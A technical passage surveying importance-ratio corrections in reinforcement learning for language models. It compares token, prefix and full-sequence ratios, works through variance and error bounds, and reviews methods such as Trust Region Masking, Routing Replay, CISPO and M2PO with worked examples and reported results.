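with $T=|y|$. The weight $\rho_{1:T}$ is the full sequence ratio. A response with token ratios 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 gets a weight of 1.188.

The importance-ratio correction works only if the rollout policy could have produced every response that the current policy can produce. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) assume this throughout *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* and call it necessary for all methods of this kind. A language model gives every token some probability, so the condition holds unless the generation software removes unlikely tokens before sampling.

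The ratios have one property that much of what follows relies on. Given the text so far, a token ratio averages to 1 under the rollout policy:

$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=1.$$

The same is true of the product of all ratios after token $t$, given the text up to $t$. The weights make some responses count more and others less without changing the total.

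### What each ratio corrects

Consider the part of the gradient that belongs to token $t$. It multiplies the reward by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and by some ratio. On average, a ratio that covers a token has the same effect as sampling that token from the current policy. Tokens outside the ratio still follow the rollout policy. The three candidates therefore average the reward over three different kinds of response:

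| Weight on the outcome reward | Tokens before $t$ come from | Token $t$ comes from | Tokens after $t$ come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio, $r_t$ | rollout policy | current policy | rollout policy |
| Prefix ratio, $\rho_{1:t}=r_1\cdots r_t$ | current policy | current policy | rollout policy |
| Full sequence ratio, $\rho_{1:T}$ | current policy | current policy | current policy |

PPO and GRPO use the token ratio, so with an outcome reward they estimate the expected reward if the old model wrote the opening, the new model chose one token, and the old model finished the solution. Estimating the expected reward of a response written entirely by the new model from the old model's samples requires the full sequence ratio.

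### When the prefix ratio is enough

The full product is unnecessary if something else accounts for the later tokens. The policy gradient can use an advantage in place of the reward, and the advantage under the current policy, $A_t^{\theta}=V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-V_\theta(x,y_{<t})$, depends only on the text up to token $t$. It already averages over everything the current policy might write next. The ratio then has to correct only the tokens up to $t$:

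$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{1:t}\,A_t^{\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) and *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both derive this formula. Cai, Wu and colleagues split the weight into two factors. The factor $\rho_{1:t-1}$ corrects for the difference in how often the two policies reach the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ corrects for the difference in how often they then choose that token. PPO and GRPO keep $r_t$ and set $\rho_{1:t-1}$ to 1.

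The formula requires the advantage of the current policy, and an observed outcome reward cannot take its place. The rest of the response came from the rollout policy, so the reward reflects how well that policy finishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[R\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]=V_{\text{old}}(x,y_{\le t}),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho_{t+1:T}\,R\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]=V_\theta(x,y_{\le t}).$$

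The ratios after token $t$ convert the expected outcome reward when the old policy completes the response into the expected reward when the current policy completes it. An exact correction for an outcome reward therefore includes them. Their product, multiplied by the prefix ratio through token $t$, gives the importance ratio for the full sequence.

In recent work, Lei and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all prove the prefix formula for a token-level advantage but then build algorithms that use the group's outcome advantage. Zhang and colleagues state in their proof that the advantage depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to $t$. An observed outcome also depends on later tokens, so their result that the prefix ratio is unbiased does not apply to the algorithm they trained. These algorithms may still improve on those that use the token ratio, because they account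 for earlier tokens.

Older reinforcement learning research has a similar rule called per-decision importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues introduced in 2000. The rule works because, as Liu and colleagues explain, earlier rewards cannot depend on later decisions. If a program graded each reasoning step as the model wrote it, the grade for step three would need only the ratios up to the end of that step. A single reward at the end depends on every token, so the same rule gives the full sequence ratio.

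### The variance of a long product

The full sequence ratio removes the bias, but a product of thousands of factors is very noisy. Zhang and colleagues work out how noisy under the assumption that the token ratios are independent. The relevant measure of distance between the two policies at one position is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi_t^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[(r_t-1)^2\big],$$

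which is the variance of the token ratio. The average of $r_t^2$ is then $1+\chi_t^2$. For independent factors, the average of a squared product is the product of the averages, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\chi_i^2)-1.$$

Suppose the divergence is 0.001 at every position. A typical token ratio then differs from 1 by about 3%, which looks harmless, but the variance of the product grows almost exponentially with length:

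| Tokens in the product | Variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 59 |
| 10,000 | about 21,900 |

For a response of 4,096 tokens, the token ratio has a variance of 0.001 at every position. The variance of the prefix ratio rises from 0.001 at the first token to 59 at the last, while the full sequence ratio has a variance of 59 at every position. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of samples by one plus the variance of their weights. By this rule, 512 such responses weighted by the full sequence ratio contain about as much information as nine on-policy responses.

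Cai and colleagues assume that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, which leads to nearly the same variance. The median weight in a large sample is then only 0.13, while about 1.6% of responses have a weight above 10 and supply 45% of the total weight. The estimate from a batch would be misleading if the batch contained none of these responses, and would mostly reflect a single response if it contained one.

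Token ratios in real training are not exactly independent, but one measurement suggests that treating them as independent is a reasonable approximation. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of their sum over $t$ tokens should grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. Zhang and colleagues measured this standard deviation for a 4-billion-parameter model at three points in training and found that it closely followed a $\sqrt{t}$ curve.

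The problem with the raw product also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) tried an approximate version of the full ratio on these models and found it "practically unusable" because the ratios became extremely large or small.

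Zhang and colleagues also prove, without assuming independence, that the prefix ratio has a lower variance than the full sequence ratio whenever the policies differ at some later point that the rollout policy can reach. The later ratios average to 1, so for a quantity that depends only on the prefix, they add noise and correct nothing. However, training depends on the variance of the whole gradient estimate, and Liu and colleagues show that a lower-variance ratio does not guarantee a lower-variance estimate. In one of their two-step examples, the estimate had a variance of 0.12 with full weights and 0.24 with per-decision weights. Both methods add up terms from different steps, and errors in those terms can cancel or reinforce each other. Over long horizons, Liu and colleagues find that full weights have exponentially large variance under mild assumptions, while shorter products can do much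 better in some cases.

### The first-order expansion

The token ratio avoids this noise because the token-level objective replaces the product with a sum. To see what the replacement leaves out, write each token ratio as $r_t=1+d_t$, where $d_t$ is the relative change in the token's probability. Multiplying out gives

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+d_t)=1+\sum_t d_t+\sum_{i<j}d_id_j+\sum_{i<j<k}d_id_jd_k+\cdots$$

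The token-level objective keeps the 1 and the first sum:

$$J(\theta)\approx J(\theta_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\Big].$$

Since $\nabla_\theta d_t=\nabla_\theta r_t=r_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, the gradient of this approximation is the usual token-level update before clipping and length averaging. Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team use the expansion to justify training on token ratios when the reward is for the whole response. Subtracting a baseline from $R$ does not change the expected value, because each $d_t$ averages to zero given the earlier text.

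The omitted terms are products of changes at different positions, so they capture the effects of changing several tokens' probabilities together. For example, $d_id_j$ is large only if the update changed the probabilities of both tokens $i$ and $j$. A response of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million such pairs, plus all the combinations of three or more tokens.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the approximation works when the two policies are close. The variance calculation shows that they must be close over the whole response, which small changes at each token do not guarantee. With a divergence of 0.001 and 4,096 independent ratios, the sum of the $d_t$ has a variance of 4.1, and the cross terms add another 55. At 100 tokens, the sum accounts for 0.100 of the total 0.105. These figures describe how much of the weight the approximation discards, but not the error in expected reward, which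 also depends on whether the discarded part is related to success.

Tang, Valko and Munos (2020), in *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization*, developed the expansion for reinforcement learning in general. The first-order term is the objective behind PPO and corrects one decision at a time. The second-order term corrects two decisions at different steps, and the sum of all orders equals full importance sampling. Tang and colleagues report that adding higher-order terms improved several distributed training algorithms, in which the acting and learning copies of a policy normally differ.

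For a language model, the pairwise sum would be easy to compute because

$$\sum_{i<j}d_id_j=\tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_t d_t\Big)^2-\sum_t d_t^2\Big].$$

The obstacle is noise. Tang and colleagues warn that each added order can raise the variance, up to that of the full product.

### The two choices under a new policy

The earlier two-choice example, which rewards matching letters, is short enough to calculate everything. The rollout policy again picks each letter at even odds. Suppose that after several updates the current policy picks A first with probability 0.7, picks A after A with probability 0.8, and picks B after B with probability 0.6. Its true expected reward is

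$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.6=0.74.$$

The stored responses come from the rollout policy, which produces each of the four possible responses a quarter of the time:

| Response | Reward | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Full ratio | $d_1+d_2$ | $d_1d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.24 | +1.0 | +0.24 |
| AB | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| BA | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.6 | +0.08 |
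| BB | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

Weighting by the full ratio gives the correct expected reward, $(2.24+0.72)/4=0.74$. The token-level objective adds $(1.0-0.2)/4=0.20$ to the old expected reward of 0.50, and so predicts 0.70. The missing 0.04 is the average of the cross term over the rewarded responses, $(0.24-0.08)/4$. The cross term contributes because the current policy picks A more often and has also become better at matching after A than after B, so each change increases the gain from the other.

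The gradient shows the effect on training more clearly. Let $p$ be the probability of A first, $a$ the probability of A after A, and $b$ the probability of B after B. The expected reward is $pa+(1-p)b$, and its partial derivatives with respect to $p$, $a$, and $b$ are $a-b$, $p$, and $1-p$. The table compares this true gradient with the expected gradient from each way of weighting the outcome reward.

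| Probability | True slope | Token ratio | Prefix ratio | Full sequence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A after A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B after B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The token ratio causes two kinds of error. First, it gives both second choices a slope of 0.5, because the rollout policy began with each letter half the time. The prefix ratio corrects this. Second, it makes neither opening look better, because both led to success half the time under the rollout policy. The prefix ratio does not correct this, because it equals the token ratio at the first choice. Identifying A as the better opening now requires either the later ratios or the current policy's advantages, which are $0.8-0.74=+0.06$ for A and $0.6-0.74=-0.14$ for B.

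A more accurate critic for the rollout policy would not fix the token-level objective. With the true advantages of that policy, the first choice has an advantage of 0 and the second has $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. Weighting these by the token ratios gives $(0.8-0.2-0.4+0.6)/4=0.20$, the same predicted gain as before. This holds in general because equal credit already matches the rollout policy's true advantages on average, so using the true advantages instead removes noise without changing the expected objective.

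### The exact remainder for long responses

For longer responses, a formula can collect all the cross terms at once. It starts from a way to split a product, here with three ratios:

$$r_1r_2r_3-1=(r_1-1)\,r_2r_3+(r_2-1)\,r_3+(r_3-1).$$

The intermediate terms cancel when the right-hand side is multiplied out. The same pattern works for any number of ratios. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over the rollout policy gives

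$$J(\theta)-J(\theta_{\text{old}})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-1)\Big]}_{\text{token-level objective}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}r_j\Big)\Big]}_{\text{remainder }\Delta}.$$

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proves this identity, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) states it in the same form. The identity is exact no matter how far apart the policies are. In the two-choice example, the remainder is $[0.4(1-1.6)-0.4(1-1.2)]/4=-0.04$, and subtracting it from the predicted gain of 0.20 gives the true gain of 0.24.

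*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the token-level objective as setting the product of later ratios to 1. The last token has no later ratios, so its term in the remainder is always zero, but the first token of a long response has thousands, and their product can be far from 1.

Lei, Zhang and Cai and their colleagues instead fault the token ratio for ignoring the earlier tokens. Both descriptions are correct. Li and colleagues give a second exact formula for the same error, in which the rollout policy's advantages replace the reward. Let $g_t$ be the average advantage of the token that the current policy would choose after a given text, as judged by the rollout policy's values. Then

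$$-\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}[g_t]-\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[g_t]\Big).$$

The error now appears as a shift in the texts that precede each token. In the example, $g_2$ is 0.3 after A and 0.1 after B. The current policy reaches A 70% of the time, for an average of 0.24, while the rollout policy reaches it half the time, for an average of 0.20, so the difference is again 0.04. If step $i$ comes before step $j$, the effect of a joint change at both steps can be described as a later effect missing at $i$ or an earlier effect missing at $j$.

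The sum of $\rho_{1:t}A_t^{\text{old}}$ over all tokens, averaged over responses sampled from the rollout policy, equals the exact gain in expected reward, even though it uses the old advantages. Its gradient is also exact, but only if the algorithm differentiates every ratio in the prefix, so that a later advantage also updates the earlier tokens. An algorithm that treats the earlier ratios as fixed weights and updates only token $t$ loses this effect, so it needs the current policy's advantage to get the exact gradient.

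### Why nothing is lost at the first update

At the first update on a new batch, the current policy and the rollout policy are the same, so every token ratio is 1 and every $d_t$ is 0. Each term of the remainder is a product of at least two deviations, so the remainder is zero. Its gradient is also zero, because differentiating one factor leaves another that is still zero. The token, prefix and full ratios all give the same gradient at this point.

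For small policy changes, the error then grows from zero with the square of the change. If the current policy in the example had moved half as far from the rollout policy, to probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.55, the predicted gain would halve, from 0.20 to 0.10, and the error would fall to a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.01.

In real systems, one thing can disturb this starting point. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Zheng and colleagues separate the two sources of change in the token ratio:

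$$r_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta}^{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

The superscripts mark the software that computed each probability. At the first update, the staleness factor is exactly 1, but the mismatch factor may not be. The size of the resulting error depends on response length, the age of the data and the software.

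### Which dependencies the token ratio misses

Token ratios do not treat tokens as independent, so they do not miss dependencies across steps in that sense. Each ratio compares a token's probabilities given all the earlier text, and the reward depends on the complete response. In the example, token-level training raises the probability of A after A and of B after B, so the model learns to match its second choice to its first.

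The claim is true of changes in the policy. When several updates use the same responses, the token-level objective adds up the effect that the change at each step would have if it were the only change. It can therefore give the same estimate for policies with different expected rewards. Suppose a second policy also picks A first with probability 0.7 but has the other two probabilities swapped, 0.6 for A after A and 0.8 for B after B. Its expected reward is $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.8=0.66$, compared with 0.74 for the first policy. The token-level estimate is 0.70 for both.

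New responses would reveal the difference. If the second policy generated the next batch, starting with A would succeed 60% of the time and starting with B 80%, so the first update on that batch would lower the probability of starting with A. Token-level training can therefore learn how its changes interact only after collecting new data. Until then, it may keep updating the policy in a direction that the interaction has made worse.

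## When the omission matters: long responses, old data and mismatched software

The error from training on token ratios can grow with each further update on the same responses, and a mismatch between the sampling and training engines can introduce some error even at the first update. The theoretical bounds on this error are very loose for long responses, so most of the useful evidence comes from training runs.

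### Bounds on the error

Li and colleagues derive several upper bounds in their paper on Trust Region Masking (TRM), using two measures of the distance between the two policies. The first, $\tau$, is the largest total variation distance for the next token in any context. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The second, $\kappa$, is the largest KL divergence for the next token. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

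The classical bound starts from the formula that expresses the error as a shift in the texts before each token:

1. Changing the policy at one token changes the expected reward by at most $2\tau$.
2. Each earlier token adds at most $\tau$ to the distance between the texts that the two policies write. Before token $t$, this distance is therefore at most $(t-1)\tau$.
3. The error at token $t$ is at most twice the product of these limits, or $4(t-1)\tau^2$.

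Adding up the tokens gives

$$|\Delta|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}4(t-1)\tau^2=2T(T-1)\tau^2\le T(T-1)\kappa,$$

where the last step uses Pinsker's inequality, $\tau^2\le\kappa/2$. The bound grows with the square of the length because a change at any token can affect every later one. At 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, it equals 1,677, which is useless when the maximum reward is 1.

Li and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. First, they sum the KL divergences along a response and convert the sum into a total variation distance, which takes a square root, so the shift in the preceding text grows with $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$. Second, they use the distance between the policies over whole responses, written here as $K$ for the KL divergence and $V$ for the total variation distance.

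| Bound | Further assumptions | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\kappa$ | none | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\kappa$ | none | 35.0 |
| $2T\sqrt{\kappa K}$ | $K=0.01$ | 8.2 |
| $4T\tau V$ | $\tau=0.005$, $V=0.05$ | 4.1 |

Even the smallest value exceeds the maximum reward. The last two values also depend on the assumption that the policies differ noticeably in only a few places, since $K=0.01$ means the average divergence per token is about 1/40 of the maximum. If $V=0.05$, the expected reward can change by at most 0.05, and the bound on the error is 82 times that. Without these assumptions, the second bound is below 1 only if the response is shorter than about 380 tokens or, at the full length, the divergence is below 0.000003.

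The actual error may be small even when its upper bound is large, so we cannot tell from this kind of argument whether an update on a long response helps.

### The condition behind the guarantee

TRM computes the KL divergence at every token of a response and discards the whole response if any value exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues describe the result as a "non-vacuous" guarantee of improvement, but it applies only when the token-level objective predicts a gain larger than the bound. In the example above, the predicted gain would have to exceed 4.1, and that prediction would itself be badly wrong.

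The guarantee also requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the rollout policy can reach, including those absent from the batch. No batch can establish this, because a language model can reach an enormous number of contexts. If the condition fails, the bound no longer applies, as the paper acknowledges in a remark. The paper recommends checking that TRM accepts more than 70% of responses, but TRM discards nothing when the condition holds, so even one discarded response shows that the condition has failed.

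TRM also has a proven guarantee that doesn't require this condition. It subtracts several penalties from the predicted gain. One penalty is the share of responses discarded, so discarding 10% cancels a predicted gain of 0.10. The ICML 2026 abstract makes the more modest claim that TRM "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds". The case for TRM therefore depends on whether it helps in practice.

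### What engine mismatch does to training

Unlike staleness, engine mismatch comes from arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions affects the last digits. Generation software uses an order optimized for speed, and may also use lower precision than the training software.

The differences are usually tiny, with rare exceptions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two kinds of software on one sentence written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the probabilities nearly agreed, but at one position the generation software ranked "that" first while the training software ranked a colon first. In a training run with a smaller model, the largest difference in log-probability within a batch could reach about 1, meaning one probability was about 2.7 times the other. *LongCat-Next*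 (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, found that severe mismatch in a few tokens, or even one, often sets off a collapse. Such a token may have a probability above 0.4 in generation and only 0.01 in training.

Engine mismatch alone can ruin training. The zero-mismatch study tested this by building VeXact, a generation engine that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. The study then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with one update per batch, which rules out staleness. With standard generation software, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534.

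Including the mismatch in the token ratio did not fully solve the problem. In GRPO runs with a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model, VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. The reward eventually fell to nearly zero when the ratio used old probabilities recomputed by the training software, which leaves the mismatch out, and to about 0.4 when the ratio used the generation software's probabilities. The study suggests that the optimiser was improving the training software's version of the model, and that some improvements did not carry over to generation. Over the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

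More precise arithmetic can prevent much of the mismatch. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model whose reward did not rise until the developers switched its output layer to 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between generation and training probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

### Expert routing and Routing Replay

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. At each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and activates the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference between the generation and training software can lead them to use different experts for the same text and weights, and the token's probability may jump. Staleness has a similar effect, because an update can change which experts the router activates. The token ratio then compares two different sub-networks.

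Routing Replay prevents this by reusing recorded expert choices during training. Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team compare two versions. In R2, the training software records the experts it selects with the rollout policy's weights and reuses them in later updates. In R3, it uses the experts the generation software selected. Both reduce staleness, and R3 also reduces engine mismatch.

R2 and R3 both introduce a bias because they train the model with expert choices from an older version of it, whereas the deployed model will make its own. R2 avoids this bias at the first update, when the recorded experts are those the training software would select anyway. R3 can introduce it from the start.

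### The MiniRL experiments

In December 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. To make the mismatch large, they used 8-bit numbers in the generation software and 16-bit numbers in the training software. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems. They tested the model on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each.

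The baseline, MiniRL, stays close to the plain token-level policy gradient. It weights each token by its full ratio, including the mismatch, and caps this weight at 5. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and MiniRL does not divide by response length. A separate test for clipping each token uses only the staleness factor, with a range from 0.8 to 1.27.

With one update per batch, the data is not stale, so the ratio corrects only for engine mismatch. Plain MiniRL gave the best scores and the most stable training. Without the mismatch correction, training soon collapsed and the model's output varied much less. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores, as one would expect, since it changes the objective. R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve the scores, and it did not prevent the collapse when the correction was missing.

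The team then made two, four or eight updates per batch. With two or four, leaving out either clipping or Routing Replay led to an early collapse. R2 did better than R3 with two updates. R3 did better with four and eight, where R2 could not keep training stable. A plausible explanation is that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the data are nearly fresh, but not when they are staler. Once training was stable, on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores.

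### The case for keeping the token-level objective

The first-order expansion justifies a token-level objective only while the two policies stay close. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep the token ratio, which avoids the very high variance of the full sequence ratio, and try to keep the approximation accurate. They do this by correcting the software mismatch, limiting staleness through clipping and replaying expert choices.

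The experiments show that this recipe can train a large model on long responses, but not that it beats a sequence-level alternative, because the team did not test one in the same setting and left other clipping strategies to future work. The on-policy runs also provide little evidence for choosing between the token ratio and the full sequence ratio, because the two could differ in those runs only through the software mismatch.

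R3 did not help in on-policy training, which shows that bringing the policies closer is not enough if the method also changes what the model is learning to do. Some evidence from very old data also suggests that token-level training can work even where the first-order expansion is far from accurate.

### What clipping lets through

PPO does not clip a token with a large ratio and a negative advantage, so training can still lower the token's probability if earlier updates have raised it.

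This reasoning fails under engine mismatch, because the ratio can be large even when training hasn't raised the token's probability. Suppose the generation software gave a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900, and if the response was wrong, the token enters the update with 900 times its normal weight. Li and colleagues use the same two probabilities but assign 0.9 to the generation software, which would make the ratio about 0.001 by their own definition. Their point about clipping holds with the two values swapped, as in the example above. The generation software samples such a token only once in a thousand tries, but a batch of long responses contains millions of tokens.

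In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO clipping increased the gap between the generation and training software and lowered the AIME 2025 score, compared with token ratios alone. This seems to contradict the MiniRL result that clipping is essential. The results may differ because of how MiniRL separates the two factors. Engine mismatch cannot trigger MiniRL's clipping test, and its cap of 5 prevents a weight of 900.

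### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that masking only the outlying tokens is inadequate because it leaves the policies as far apart as before. TRM also leaves them as far apart, because it removes the response from the update without changing either policy. A better reason to discard the whole response is that one extreme token may be a sign that the rest of the response is unreliable evidence about the current policy.

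In the AIME experiments, TRM kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest divergence in a response or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed separately but worked together, perhaps because the first catches isolated spikes and the second catches gradual drift. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the bounds above, so those bounds cannot explain the improvement. The evidence comes from one model and a 30-problem test.

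A limit on the largest divergence discards long responses more often, because they have more tokens that can exceed it. If each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the limit, TRM keeps 99% of 1,000-token responses but 74% of 30,000-token ones. For reasoning models, this could discourage long solutions. The paper proposes length-neutral alternatives. The simplest averages $|r_t-1|$ over the response.

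*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a model from DeepSeek, describes a more selective rule. Training ignores a response if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. The old probabilities come directly from the generation software, so the test covers both staleness and mismatch. It removes wrong answers that the current policy has become much less likely to write. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

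This rule does not close the gap in PPO's clipping, because a ratio of 900 contributes a negative term to the sum and moves the response away from the threshold. An isolated error in the other direction also barely changes the average. In a response of 10,000 tokens, a single drop in a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 raises the average by only 0.0007. DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but does not measure the mask's separate effect.

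DeepSeek combines the mask with two other measures. One, called Keep Routing, reuses the generation software's expert choices as R3 does, and DeepSeek considers it crucial for stability. When the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens, the other measure applies the same exclusions to the current policy, so that both policies choose from the same set of tokens.

### Capping the weight while keeping the gradient

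Clipping can also exclude too many tokens. *MiniMax-M1* reports that it often excluded words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which can mark a change of direction in a solution. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so a small absolute increase produced a large probability ratio. Many passed the upper clipping limit after the first update and contributed nothing to the remaining 15 updates on the batch.

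Their algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight of a token but never removes its gradient. The contribution of one token is

$$\min(r_t,c)\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is the cap and the software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. A token with a ratio of 900 and a negative advantage now has a weight of only $c$. But a token with a positive advantage continues to gain probability after its ratio passes the cap, when PPO would have stopped.

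On a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps. MiniMax later adapted it for its M2 models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). CISPO still carries a risk because it doesn't stop updating a token whose probability has already moved too far, and Zheng and colleagues connect this with the collapses they saw without clipping. MiniMax lowered its cap on token weights and its limit on overall gradient size after the later parts of long responses became incoherent. It attributed the incoherence to an excess of long wrong answers, which may have little to do with the continued updates.

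A single cap on the ratio also treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that engine mismatch behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift varies much less with the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.027, a ratio of 2.7, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996, a ratio of 1.006. A cap of 2 would therefore reduce the weight of the first token but could never affect the second. The paper's method limits the shift instead, which caps the ratio more tightly for more confident predictions. It had the highest average score over five benchmarks among the methods tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

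### Training on very old data

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, tested training on much older responses. Apart from an initial phase that used responses from the base model, every response was at least 256 updates old when the model trained on it. GRPO with ordinary clipping remained stable but lost accuracy. Without clipping, accuracy was higher at first, sometimes matching that with fresh data, but training then collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained useful information, and clipping was discarding some of it. The tokens with the largest ratio changes tended to be those where the model's next-token predictions were least certain.

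M2PO sets a limit for the whole batch instead of for each token. It considers only tokens that PPO could clip, which are those whose probability has already moved in the direction of the advantage. It averages $(\log r_t)^2$ over these tokens. If the average exceeds 0.04, it masks the token with the largest value and recalculates, repeating until the average no longer exceeds 0.04. The probabilities of a few tokens can therefore move far from their values under the old policy, as long as most do not.

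The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks. Fresh data here are up to three updates old.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, old data | M2PO, old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO masked 0.06% of tokens, while GRPO clipped 1.22%. CISPO and several other methods broke down early at this level of staleness, though they were not designed for it. Each reported score comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the same benchmarks, which inflates every method's results and may hide declines late in training.

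The accuracy of the first-order expansion does not easily explain these results. If the token ratios were independent and each had a variance of 0.004, a tenth of M2PO's limit, the variance of the full sequence ratio over 4,096 tokens would exceed ten million, and the expansion would leave out nearly all of that variance. Yet training on token ratios matched training on fresh data. An update can apparently point in a useful direction even when the objective poorly estimates the new policy's expected reward, possibly because many tokens that helped the old policy still help the new one.

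The differences between these methods are easiest to see on two tokens, each in a long response where the other probabilities have hardly changed. The first has a negative advantage, and its probability rises from 0.001 in generation to 0.9 in training. The second has a positive advantage, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.015. The token ratios are 900 and 1.5. Each method's ratio includes the mismatch.

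| Method | Ratio 900, negative advantage | Ratio 1.5, positive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO clipping | weight of 900 | no gradient |
| TRM with a limit of 0.05 | discards the response | weight of 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's mask with GRPO clipping | weight of 900 | no gradient |
| CISPO | weight equal to the cap | weight of 1.5, or the cap if lower |
| M2PO | weight of 900 | weight of 1.5, unless the batch exceeds its limit |

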